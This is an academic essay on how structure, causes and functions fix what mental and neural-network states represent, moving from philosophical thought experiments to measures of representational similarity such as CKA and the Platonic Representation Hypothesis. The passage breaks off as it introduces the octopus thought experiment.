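Suppose a fox has seven inner states, v₀ to v₆, each linked to two of the others so that they form a ring. The days of the week also form a ring if the only relation considered is "is next to". Of the 5,040 ways to pair the seven states with the seven days, 14 preserve this relation, because v₀ can go with any day and v₁ with either neighbour of that day, and these two choices settle the other five. A ring of seven has 14 symmetries, or ways of mapping it onto itself that keep neighbours together. Structure alone therefore narrows what the fox's states represent to 14 possibilities, which differ from one another only by these symmetries.

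Giving the links a direction removes half of the pairings. If each link runs one way and the outer relation is "comes the day before", v₁ must be paired with the day after v₀'s day, which leaves 7 pairings. If something also ties v₀ to Monday, only 1 is left. Without a direction, tying v₀ to Monday would leave 2, because the fox's week could still run backwards.

The tie to a particular day could be causal. If church bells trigger v₆, and they ring only on Sundays, then v₆ corresponds to Sunday. If the ring has a direction, this also fixes which days the other six states correspond to, even if nothing outside the fox ever triggers them. The tie could also come from how the fox uses a state. If the fox raids the bins whenever v₃ is active, and this works because people put their bins out on Thursdays, then v₃ corresponds to Thursday.

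Richer relations can also break the symmetry, without tying any state to a day. Saturday and Sunday are the only neighbouring days with little traffic. If exactly two neighbouring states share some feature, and this matches "both are quiet", then two pairings of states with days remain, or one if the cycle also has a direction. But this works only if the states are already about days, because a circular railway with seven stations, two of them quiet neighbours, has the same structure.

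O'Brien uses behaviour to choose between days and stations. On his view, a system's dispositions to behave anchor its vehicles to a domain, such as the temperature of the air around a thermostat, and resemblance then determines which temperature each vehicle represents. But resemblance needs to be supplemented more than he allows, because the fox's undirected ring still fits the week in 14 ways even once the week is fixed as the domain. Even the thermostat has this problem, because its strip and the air both vary continuously. The order of the curvatures would match the order of the temperatures just as well if each curvature went with a temperature one degree higher. Something besides order has to fix the scale, such as the temperature at which the furnace lights.

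### The disjunction problem

Anchors could come from causes, but causes have their own determinacy problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a state that is usually caused by dogs but sometimes by a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and a person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake.

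Choosing the thing that correlates best with the state does not help. As Shea points out, a disjunction always does at least as well as either of its parts:

P(dog or horse | state) ≥ P(dog | state).

Some defenders of structural representation think they escape this problem. If a map's content comes from its layout, then using the map in the wrong town does not add that town to its content. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, reply that the problem returns in another form. They imagine a map of Madison, Wisconsin, that also fits the layout of Waterbury. The less detail the map has, the more places it fits, until it could serve as a map of an amusement park or an office. Its content could then be "Madison or Waterbury", just as the other state's content could be "dog or horse".

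Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that structural theorists face a dilemma. If these theorists accept that the map represents everything it resembles, its content is too indeterminate to explain anyone's behaviour. If they say that the map represents Madison because someone uses it to get around Madison, then use fixes the content, as it does for detectors in Dretske's theory, and a set of detectors put to the same use would work just as well.

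They are right that resemblance can't determine which of the two cities the map represents, but it doesn't follow that use alone determines the map's content. A visitor who learns that the map is of Madison can find several hundred streets without anyone having to connect each line to its street. A set of detectors would need a separate connection for each street. Similarly, linking one of the fox's states to Sunday was enough to fix what all seven represented, provided that the ring had a direction.

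### Accurate maps of the wrong place

Suppose a printer puts a bridge one street too far north on a map of Madison. If a map represents whatever it resembles, this one is an accurate map of some other town, real or imaginary, whose bridge is one street further north, and no map could be wrong.

The same happens with thoughts. Suppose a child believes that the days run Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday. If an idea's place in the order fixed its content, the child's idea of the day after Monday would be an idea of Tuesday, and the child would have the order right but the names mixed up. For the child to be wrong about the order, something else must make that idea an idea of Wednesday, such as its link with the day of the swimming lesson. A structure can misrepresent how things are related only if something other than the relations among its parts determines what those parts represent.

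Cummins accepted that resemblance fixes content, and he explained error as a difference between a representation's content and its target. As Nirshberg and Shapiro describe his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, isomorphism is enough for representation, so a vehicle represents everything with the same structure. The function of producing the vehicle on a particular occasion then limits which of these things matter. The same distinction between content and target explained why a tourist with a map of Lyon gets lost in Marseille. The misprinted map's content is a town with a northern bridge and its target is Madison, so the error is the difference between that town and Madison.

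Nirshberg and Shapiro think that Cummins's appeal to function puts him on the second horn of their dilemma, although they don't examine his view in detail. Function does fix the target, but structure still determines what the error is, because finding what is wrong with the map requires comparing its layout with the town's. The drawback of Cummins's view is that no vehicle is false in itself. Most people would call the misprinted map a bad map of Madison, rather than a good map of no actual place that someone has misapplied.

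### Bartels against Pero and Suárez

Bartels also separates content from target, and takes the content to be the whole class of structures that stand in the right homomorphism to the vehicle. A causal or intentional "representational mechanism" then picks out the target, and the vehicle represents only what this mechanism picks out. It represents the target correctly if the target belongs to the class, and misrepresents it otherwise.

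Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, object that the mechanism alone determines what a vehicle represents. Before it picks a target, nothing distinguishes a structure that the vehicle misrepresents from one that it doesn't represent. And since the mechanism can pick a target outside the class, a vehicle can represent something without any homomorphism between them. They also identify a kind of error that Bartels's account cannot describe in structural terms. Suppose a map's target is Madison, but someone takes the map to be of Waterbury because it fits Waterbury equally well. Both cities are in the class, so no structural fact makes this a mistake.

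The last point seems unanswerable, but the others prove less than Pero and Suárez suggest. A mechanism that only picked out Madison would be like pointing at the city, which can't be inaccurate about where a bridge is. To misrepresent Madison, the map must have some content that Madison fails to match, and Bartels can still say that homomorphism supplies it.

Pero and Suárez also argue that homomorphism is poorly suited to describing inaccuracy. Bartels requires every element of the vehicle to correspond to something in the target, and splits the two-way condition on relations into completeness and faithfulness. A map that leaves out a road breaks completeness, which Pero and Suárez call abstraction. A map that shows a road that doesn't exist breaks faithfulness, which they call pretence. When a model does both to the same elements, they call it simulation. Their example is the model of a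 gas as a collection of billiard balls. Billiard balls are hard and shiny, but gas molecules are neither. Gases conduct heat and expand freely into empty space, and nothing in the model corresponds to this. The model also implies that a gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container, but experiments show that it depends on density and temperature.

Bartels hoped to allow for such cases by weakening his conditions. Pero and Suárez accept that a weaker form of faithfulness allows for pretence. But mathematicians require at least completeness of any homomorphism, so a mapping that permits abstraction is not a homomorphism. Since nearly all models leave something out, Pero and Suárez conclude that homomorphism cannot be what makes a model represent.

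Bartels's completeness requirement is too strict about omissions. A road map isn't incomplete because it leaves out smells, and he could exclude heat conduction from the comparison in the same way. But a road map that omits one road does break completeness. His account treats this nearly correct map and a map of Tokyo alike, as vehicles whose target lies outside the class. He needs a measure of how much of the structure matches. In the child's version of the week, for instance, four of the seven steps from one day to the next are correct.

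### Functions from history

Cummins and Bartels both need something other than structure to pick out a target. For thoughts, this can't always be an intention, because the regress would start again. Many philosophers instead appeal to functions that come from evolution or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys these theories.

Shea bases content on what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if something has stabilised it. He recognises three natural sources of stabilisation:

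1. natural selection, when producing the outcome helped the system's ancestors to reproduce;
2. persistence, when producing it has helped an individual organism to survive;
3. learning from feedback, when producing it has made an individual more likely to do so again (which might make training a source of functions for a language model).

The three usually occur together, as when an animal finds food, but they can occur separately. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, which does nothing for its survival or its offspring. Some male spiders mate with females that then eat them, which serves reproduction but not persistence. Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of functions, but these functions depend on the designer's thoughts.

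Shea uses an imaginary machine that moves along a line to show how functions make error possible. The machine measures its distance from the start and subtracts this from a stored number to work out how far it still has to go. The stored number changes at random until the machine happens to reach a charging point, and then it stays fixed. Reaching the charger is now a learned function. If the charger is at 10 metres and a fault later makes the measurement 3 metres too high, the machine stops at 7 metres and its battery runs down. Because its function is to reach the charger, stopping at 7 metres is a failure, and the inaccurate measurement explains it. If resemblance alone fixed content, the measurement could instead count as an accurate record of another quantity, the distance plus 3 metres.

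Shea's conditions for exploitation require an account of a system's tasks, and task functions provide that too. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. None of the frog's tasks involves asteroids, so the match gives its brain states no content.

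### The frog and the fly

Frogs are the standard test of whether functions make content determinate enough. In the simplified version philosophers discuss, certain cells in the frog's retina each make the tongue dart to a particular place. Flies usually set these cells off, but a small black pellet on the end of a wire does too. A cell's firing might therefore represent a fly, a small dark thing, food, either a fly or a pellet, or a pattern of light on the retina.

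On Shea's account, what the frog represents depends on what explains its success. The mechanism survived because it put food into frogs. Fodor objected that if all the small dark things in the frogs' past were flies, natural selection could not have favoured catching flies over catching small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that being small and dark never nourished a frog. Pellets never nourished frogs either, so a frog that swallows one has made a mistake. The pattern of light is also a poor candidate for the content, because it helps explain how frogs catch flies only through its connection with flies.

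This leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious object", which explain the frog's success equally well. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them, which is reasonable because such a simple mechanism would not use the difference.

Karen Neander, another defender of teleological theories, disagrees about the pellet. She argues that an animal's detector has not malfunctioned when it responds to a small dark thing, and that its content should match what the animal can tell apart. On her view, the frog correctly represents something small and dark. Shea answers that this would not explain why a toad does badly when it moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't flies. His answer is convincing if the purpose of content is to explain success and failure. Neander is more interested in how toads recognise prey at all, and her description may be more useful for explaining that.

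Shea's view also differs from a causal theory. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by seeing and smelling the plants. The plants cause the inner state that guides it, but spawning succeeds because there is water, so for Shea the state represents the water.

### Swampman

If functions come from history, so does content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but no process of selection or learning has shaped him. Theories that rely on history seem to imply that he has no thoughts. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that this conflicts with many people's intuitions, and that history-based theories also fit poorly with how freely neuroscientists posit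 representations.

A theory based on resemblance and present behaviour avoids this result. Swampman's brain has the same structure and dispositions as the original's, so on O'Brien's view it should have the same contents from the start.

Shea argues that such theories give up the difference between success and failure. He imagines two machines that come into existence by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Because neither machine has a history, nothing makes catching a success and missing a failure. If a random fault then turns Catcher into a second Misser, we can say either that it misrepresents where the objects are or that it accurately represents where to put its hand to miss them, because its present dispositions fit both descriptions.

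Shea therefore accepts that such simple systems have no content when they first appear, but he thinks they soon acquire some. Once Catcher has learned from feedback or, if it is an organism, has survived by catching things, catching is one of its functions and missing is an error. He also limits the claim to simple, unconscious states, and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the beginning. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but leaves open what would fix the content of those thoughts. In scientific practice, a neuroscientist who records from a rat can safely assume that it has a past, even if they know nothing about it.

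### What is left for similarity

Similarity does not help determine what the frog's cells represent. Each cell correlates with flies at one place, evolution has given it the function of helping the frog catch them there, and the frog never uses the relations between cells. If all representation worked this way, Nirshberg and Shapiro would be right that structural theorists had lost their main advantage.

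The honeybee's dance is different. A bee that has found nectar dances at an angle that indicates the direction of the flowers, and other bees fly that way. Shea points out that a dance can have a content even if no bee has danced at exactly that angle before, because the angle has a place in an orderly mapping from angles to directions, like an unused mark on a thermometer. The dance's function extends to the new angle only because this mapping preserves structure, even if evolution selected the mapping as a whole and function therefore still fixes the content.

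In the rat, correlation determines which place each place cell represents, and similarity determines only what the links between cells represent. This allows for error. If someone moves a wall so that the walk between two places becomes much longer, the cells still represent the same places, but the link between the cells now misrepresents the distance.

Some indeterminacy remains even here, because the links between cells match the actual distances between places and the relative distances equally well. If every distance in the maze doubled, the shortest route would still be the shortest, so a rat that only compares routes would do just as well with either content. A rat that also had to judge whether the food was worth the walk would need the actual distances. How an animal uses the links can therefore rule out one of the two contents only when the difference between them affects whether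 the animal succeeds.

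## Comparing the internal geometry of neural networks

If a pattern of activity gets its content from its position among other patterns, two neural networks with different numbers of units and different wiring could have the same concepts, as long as their activation spaces had the same shape. Paul Churchland drew this conclusion, and his critics asked how anyone could compare spaces with different dimensions. Researchers now have many ways to compare them, but they still disagree about whether networks with similar geometry do the same things or represent the same things.

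### Churchland's proposal and its critics

Churchland's standard example was face perception. Each face has a position in a space whose dimensions are features such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike are close together. He drew the space with three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty. In his account, a concept is a region of such a space, and two people have similar concepts if the regions are similarly placed. Philosophers could then ask how similar two people's concepts are, instead of when they are exactly the same, which nobody had managed to explain.

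Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that this only restates the old problems in geometrical terms. If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. A theory therefore has to explain why one set of dimensions is the right one and what gives each dimension its meaning. Churchland came to think that causal links with the world give the dimensions their meaning. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a causal link with red things gives the redness dimension its content, a causal link with dogs couldn't give the concept of a dog its content. If it could, the concept's position in the space would be unnecessary.

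This is a fair challenge to the idea that position alone determines content. But a mixed view is less arbitrary than they suggest, because one causal link can determine what every part of a structure represents, as the Sunday bells did for the fox's one-way ring of days.

Their other objection concerns people whose spaces differ. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, so we can't use a distance within either space to measure how similar our concepts of Nebraska are.

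Churchland thought that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had solved this problem. Their conference paper *How Can I Know What You Think?* proposes comparing the distances between patterns of activity instead of the patterns themselves. For the colour patches described earlier, the distances in a layer of two units were 0.2 between red and orange, 1.0 between red and blue, and 1.13 between orange and blue. In another network, with a layer of five units, the same distances might be 0.3, 1.4 and 1.6. The two lists correlate above 0.99, although no unit in one network corresponds to a particular unit in the other.

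Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task, but varied the number of hidden units (those between the input and the output) and the way they encoded the inputs. The networks developed similar distances between their patterns of hidden-unit activation. In a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell presented this result as a rebuttal of Fodor and Lepore. Townsend (2023) extended the method to test the structural accounts of Churchland and of O'Brien and Opie.

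Fodor and Lepore had already replied to the work when it was published, because Churchland had cited it earlier. They point out that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while the dimensions of Churchland's face space are properties of faces, so a method for comparing brains with different numbers of neurons does not yet show how to compare minds with different beliefs. Churchland had also suggested that two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can contain a solid of the same shape, as a sheet of paper and a room can both contain the same triangle. Fodor and Lepore reply with the example of two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. The two people's concepts of a rock match on the three shared dimensions but hardly seem similar.

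The example works against Churchland's suggestion, at least if the suggestion is to compare only the shared dimensions. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space. If one network placed rocks among the animals, its distance from rocks to turtles would be too short and the correlation would fall. Fodor and Lepore's more general point still holds. A high correlation shows that two systems sort the same inputs in similar ways, but concluding that their states have similar contents requires a further argument.

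### Three measures

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty when they tried to test computer models against brain recordings. They had to match each unit in the model to a neuron or patch of brain tissue, and usually had no way to do so. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method that does not require this matching. A researcher shows both systems the same inputs and, for each system, makes a table of the dissimilarity between its responses to every pair of inputs. For 100 photographs, each table has 4,950 different pairs. A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, so identical patterns have a dissimilarity of 0. The similarity score for the two systems is the correlation between their tables.

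A number that says how alike two systems' internal arrangements of the same inputs are is a representational similarity measure. The most common one in machine learning is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of activations in the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average from its column. Let Y be the table for the second network. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, give the linear version as

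CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The table XᵀY has an entry for each pair of units, one from each network, that measures how much the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each layer has one unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate, reflect or shift either space, or scale it evenly in all directions.

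Neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of distances. For each input i, let N_X(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first network and N_Y(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. With n inputs, the score is the average proportion of neighbours that the networks share:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If a photograph of a tractor has ten nearest neighbours in each network and three of them are the same, the tractor contributes 0.3.

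These measures avoid the trick in Newman's argument because the researcher decides in advance which inputs to pair and which relation to compare. But the choice of measure still affects the result. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image-recognition networks and tested how well each measure separated families of networks with different architectures or training methods. With dissimilarity tables, average similarity was higher within families than between them by 3.95 times the typical spread of the scores. Linear CKA did almost as well, at 3.91. The separation was weaker when they allowed any linear formula for predicting one network's activations from another's, because such formulas can undo many of the differences.

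This test favours measures that pick up differences in how the networks were built. Someone who wants to know whether two networks share concepts might prefer a measure that ignores those differences. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that the field has too many competing measures and no agreed principles for what makes two neural systems alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who use dissimilarity tables can draw wrong conclusions about the mechanisms behind a match.

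### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues reported that larger and more capable networks had more similar internal representations, even when one network processed images and the other text. To compare an image network with a text network, they gave an image to one and its caption to the other. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality because the different kinds of data come from the same world.

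Their evidence depended heavily on neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, quote the original paper's finding that CKA "revealed a very weak trend of alignment between models", even among networks that process the same kind of data. Even so, other researchers later used many different measures to look for convergence.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that networks can score higher because of their size, without any real similarity. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose X and Y are tables of unrelated random numbers, each with n inputs and d units. The entries of XᵀY should then be close to zero but not exactly zero, and because they are squared, the positive and negative ones don't cancel out. Wider layers produce more of these small entries.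 If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two such tables score about 0.5 if they have 1,000 units each and about 0.89 if they have 8,000.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in the first has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the second, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap is therefore also k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the layers. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, it is 0.01.

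Depth, the number of layers, also inflates scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This growth is slow, but it adds to the effect of width.

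They correct for both effects by shuffling. Their program randomly reassigns the captions to the images, which keeps each network's own geometry intact but destroys any real connection between the two. It then repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance produces, and a threshold τ marks the level that only about 5 per cent of them exceed. The corrected score is

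(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is not above τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of networks, each with a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one space fits the other after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The pattern was the same when they replaced the images with videos.

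They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near which, but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Plato's pupil Aristotle wrote about relations. The evidence that networks are converging on neighbours is strong, but the overlap between their neighbours can correlate highly with capability and still be low. With ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, an overlap of 0.1 would be ten times the chance level, but the networks would still disagree about nine neighbours out of ten.

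To explain this pattern, Bangachev and colleagues suggest that a network represents each input as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction in the activation space. A photograph of a red tractor might combine "red", "vehicle" and "farm". Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any network that has learned the attributes well. But networks can differ in the weight and direction they give each attribute, so longer distances need not match across networks. Bangachev and colleagues also found that the representations in language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) match more closely for common words than for rare ones. We would expect this if limited training data makes the positions of rare words noisier.

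They disagree with Gröger and colleagues about why wider networks have higher CKA. They think real activations are too orderly for a comparison with random numbers to explain much, and that wider networks are more alike because a wider space lets attribute directions interfere less with each other. But the shuffling test uses the real activations and breaks only the pairing, so it doesn't assume that activations are random numbers. If wider networks had more similar overall layouts, their corrected CKA should still have risen with size, but Gröger and colleagues found no systematic rise.

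It may also be wrong to contrast local with global structure. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that neighbour overlap is both local and insensitive to exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares the minimum spanning trees of two neural networks. Each tree connects all n inputs, directly or through other inputs, using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length, like the shortest set of roads between towns that connects them all. The score is the proportion of links that the two trees share.

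You and colleagues tested the same 204 pairs with the same kind of correction. The overlap between trees was above chance for every pair and generally increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did. Across the pairs, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on global structure too, if the measure compares which inputs are linked rather than how long the links are.

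However, much of their tree reflects local structure. The tree joins all the inputs using the smallest total distance, so it must include the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can serve at most two inputs, so n inputs require at least n/2 of them. The whole tree has only n − 1 links, so at least half of them join nearest neighbours. Two networks that agreed only about nearest neighbours would therefore share much of their trees. The result does show that convergence is not confined to groups of ten neighbours, but the close agreement between the two measures is partly a consequence of how they are defined.

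The other half of their study concerns distances. They kept the links that two networks shared, but gave each one a weight that falls as its lengths in the two networks differ:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ).

D_X and D_Y are the two lengths, rescaled to make the spaces comparable. Here τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate and is unrelated to the threshold in the shuffling test. For a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

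| τ | Share of neighbour overlap that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter standard always lowers these scores, so the fall proves little by itself. The first two rows are roughly what we would see if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20 per cent. That would be good agreement between two hand-drawn maps, but it means less here because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. The increase in similarity with model size also flattened out as the standard became stricter, which is more telling. As networks become more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they group together, but the distances between those inputs don't show the same increase in similarity.

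This matters for theories of content that appeal to distance. If a network's distances represented degrees of likeness in the world, one would expect the distances in better networks to match more closely. It is safer to suppose that the networks share a ranking of things by likeness, or a division of them into groups.

### One function, many geometries

The networks in these studies also do related things, so it is tempting to treat similar geometry as a sign of similar function. In the simplest kind of network, the two can come apart completely. Suppose that a network has one hidden layer and that each layer only multiplies and adds. If x is the input, the hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of connection strengths. Let G be any table that has an inverse, so that G⁻¹G leaves everything unchanged. Then

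W₂W₁ = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

A network with the tables GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ therefore gives the same output for every input, although its hidden activity is now GW₁x. Since there are infinitely many choices of G, networks that compute the same function can have infinitely many different internal geometries.

The two-unit colour layer, with red at (0.9, 0.3), orange at (0.9, 0.1) and blue at (0.1, 0.9), shows how much can change. If the output is the first number minus the second, as a crude measure of how warm the colour looks, it is 0.6 for red, 0.8 for orange and −0.8 for blue. One possible G replaces each pair (a, b) with (3a + 4b, a/2), which changes the hidden activities to (3.9, 0.45) for red, (3.1, 0.45) for orange and (3.9, 0.05) for blue. If the output is now 3.5 times the second number minus a quarter of the first, it is again 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8.

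Red is now 0.8 from orange and 0.4 from blue, so its nearest neighbour has changed. CKA between the two layers is about 0.56, and the correlation between their lists of distances is about −0.2. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the networks treat colours differently, even though their outputs are identical.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a network of this kind can solve a task perfectly. In one example, the network learns the places of several items in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution in which the hidden activities of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the distances between the points carry no information about the hierarchy. They also took a network that was not purely linear and had learned to recognise handwritten digits, and changed its hidden activity for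 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set.

Conversely, if we change only W₂, the hidden layer keeps exactly the same geometry, but the network computes something else. Fodor and Lepore had made a related point about brains. A pattern of firing that makes a small animal flee might not do so if the same neurons were part of a larger brain, because its effect depends on what the neurons connect to.

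Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same task often end up with similar geometry. To explain this, Braun and colleagues looked for advantages that would favour a geometry suited to the task. They found that a network needs such a geometry to cope with small random errors in its connection strengths, but not to do well on new data or to cope with noise in its inputs. In the linear case, with the errors suitably scaled, the expected damage depends on the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared output connections. For the three colours, this sum is about 4.5 in the original network and about 53 in the altered one. The solutions with the smallest sum can differ by a rotation or reflection, but they all have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine.

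Ordinary training methods often lead to small connection strengths, which may favour such solutions. This would explain why elephants don't arise on their own. Similar geometry may therefore reflect the networks' robustness or training, as well as the task.

### When similarity does guarantee shared function

A later result seems to contradict this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two layers that are similar by its definition are also similar in function, for every task whose answer depends only on the input.

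Their definitions treat information in a layer as usable only if a permitted kind of formula, such as a linear formula or a large neural network, can extract it. Two layers are representationally similar if permitted formulas can reconstruct each layer's activity from the other's without loss. They are functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about the right answer that the other lacks.

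The proof relies on chaining formulas. Suppose a formula h gets the answer from layer B, and a formula s reconstructs B from layer A. Applying s and then h to A gets the same answer. So as long as the combination of two permitted formulas is also permitted, A can be used for anything that B can.

The theorem does not conflict with Braun and colleagues, because it concerns a different kind of similarity and a different kind of function. The two colour layers have different distances, but G reconstructs the second from the first and G⁻¹ does the reverse. If all linear formulas are permitted, the layers are perfectly similar, and the theorem correctly predicts that they can support the same outputs. If only rotations are permitted, the layers are dissimilar, and the theorem implies nothing about their outputs. Similarity in this sense depends on which formulas are permitted, and Almudévar and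 Ortega prove that permitting additional formulas never lowers it.

Almudévar and Ortega use "function" to mean what a suitable output layer could extract from a network's hidden layer, not what the network actually does. Changing the output weights W₂ changes the output but not the usable information in the hidden layer. Two networks with identical hidden layers could therefore give opposite answers to every question and still be functionally similar in this sense.

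The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Two layers can both contain everything needed for a task while one also contains details, such as the background of a photograph, that cannot be reconstructed from the other. When Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks, pairs with low representational similarity often had high functional similarity. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of high functional similarity also approached 1. They did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and compared layers only within the same broad type of network, so their results don't cover the comparisons between images and text that inspired the Platonic hypothesis.

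The theorem requires perfect similarity, but real scores fall short of that, and even a small shortfall can matter a great deal. Fodor and Lepore observe that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very like the same landscape without one, and that an animal's mind exists largely to notice such differences. Two layers could represent every tree and rock in the same way and have a similarity score close to 1, even if only one of them represented the tiger.

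### What agreement between networks leaves open

Landau and Keren argue, however, that even if two networks matched perfectly in geometry and function, we would still not know what either represented. Every measure described here compares networks with each other. A pattern of activity might correlate with dogs, images of dogs or the word "dog", and every distance could be the same in both networks whichever of these the pattern represented. This is the disjunction problem again, and comparing the network with a second one that has the same correlations cannot solve it.

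Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, and the ambitious reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues encourage the ambitious reading by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren accept the evidence of convergence as support for a weaker claim than either, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

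A defender of the hypothesis could reply that agreement between an image model and a language model is best explained by a common cause in the world. That inference is reasonable, but an image and its caption have several causes in common. Both depend on the scene, on a person who thought it worth photographing, and on how people sort things into kinds. Suppose that nearly all the photographs of cows in the training data show them in fields, and that the captions mention grass. Both networks might then group these examples together. The grouping could reflect cows, pastures or the sort of picture that people take in the countryside, and the networks would agree equally well in each case.

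Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the philosophical worry has practical consequences. The inflated scores in that work came from comparing networks with each other, not with properties of the world, so Landau and Keren are not quite right to describe it as showing that larger models have more chance correlations with the properties researchers want to find in them. The shuffling test removes accidental agreement between networks but not the indeterminacy of content, because cows and pastures go together in the data for a reason, and shuffling the captions would destroy the connection to cows and the connection to pastures equally.

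Landau and Keren would settle what a network represents by first identifying the vehicles inside it, then explaining how these contribute to success and failure at a task and which later parts of the network respond to them. They doubt that it makes sense to ask what a network represents apart from any task. In the cow example, a researcher could give a network a task that depends on the animal and not its surroundings, such as estimating how much milk a farm produces, and include photographs of cows in barns and on beaches. If the network did well on these photographs and its estimates depended on the pattern of activity in question, that would be evidence that the pattern represents cows, whether or not any other network had the same geometry.

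## Whether language models mirror the world or only text

Unlike an image network, which has received patterns of light that came from cows, a text-only language model has only text as its training data, inputs and outputs. It is typically trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a vast number of documents. Researchers have nevertheless found that the activation spaces of such models resemble the layout of colours, cities and the calendar. They disagree about whether the models therefore represent these things or only the words for them.

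### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

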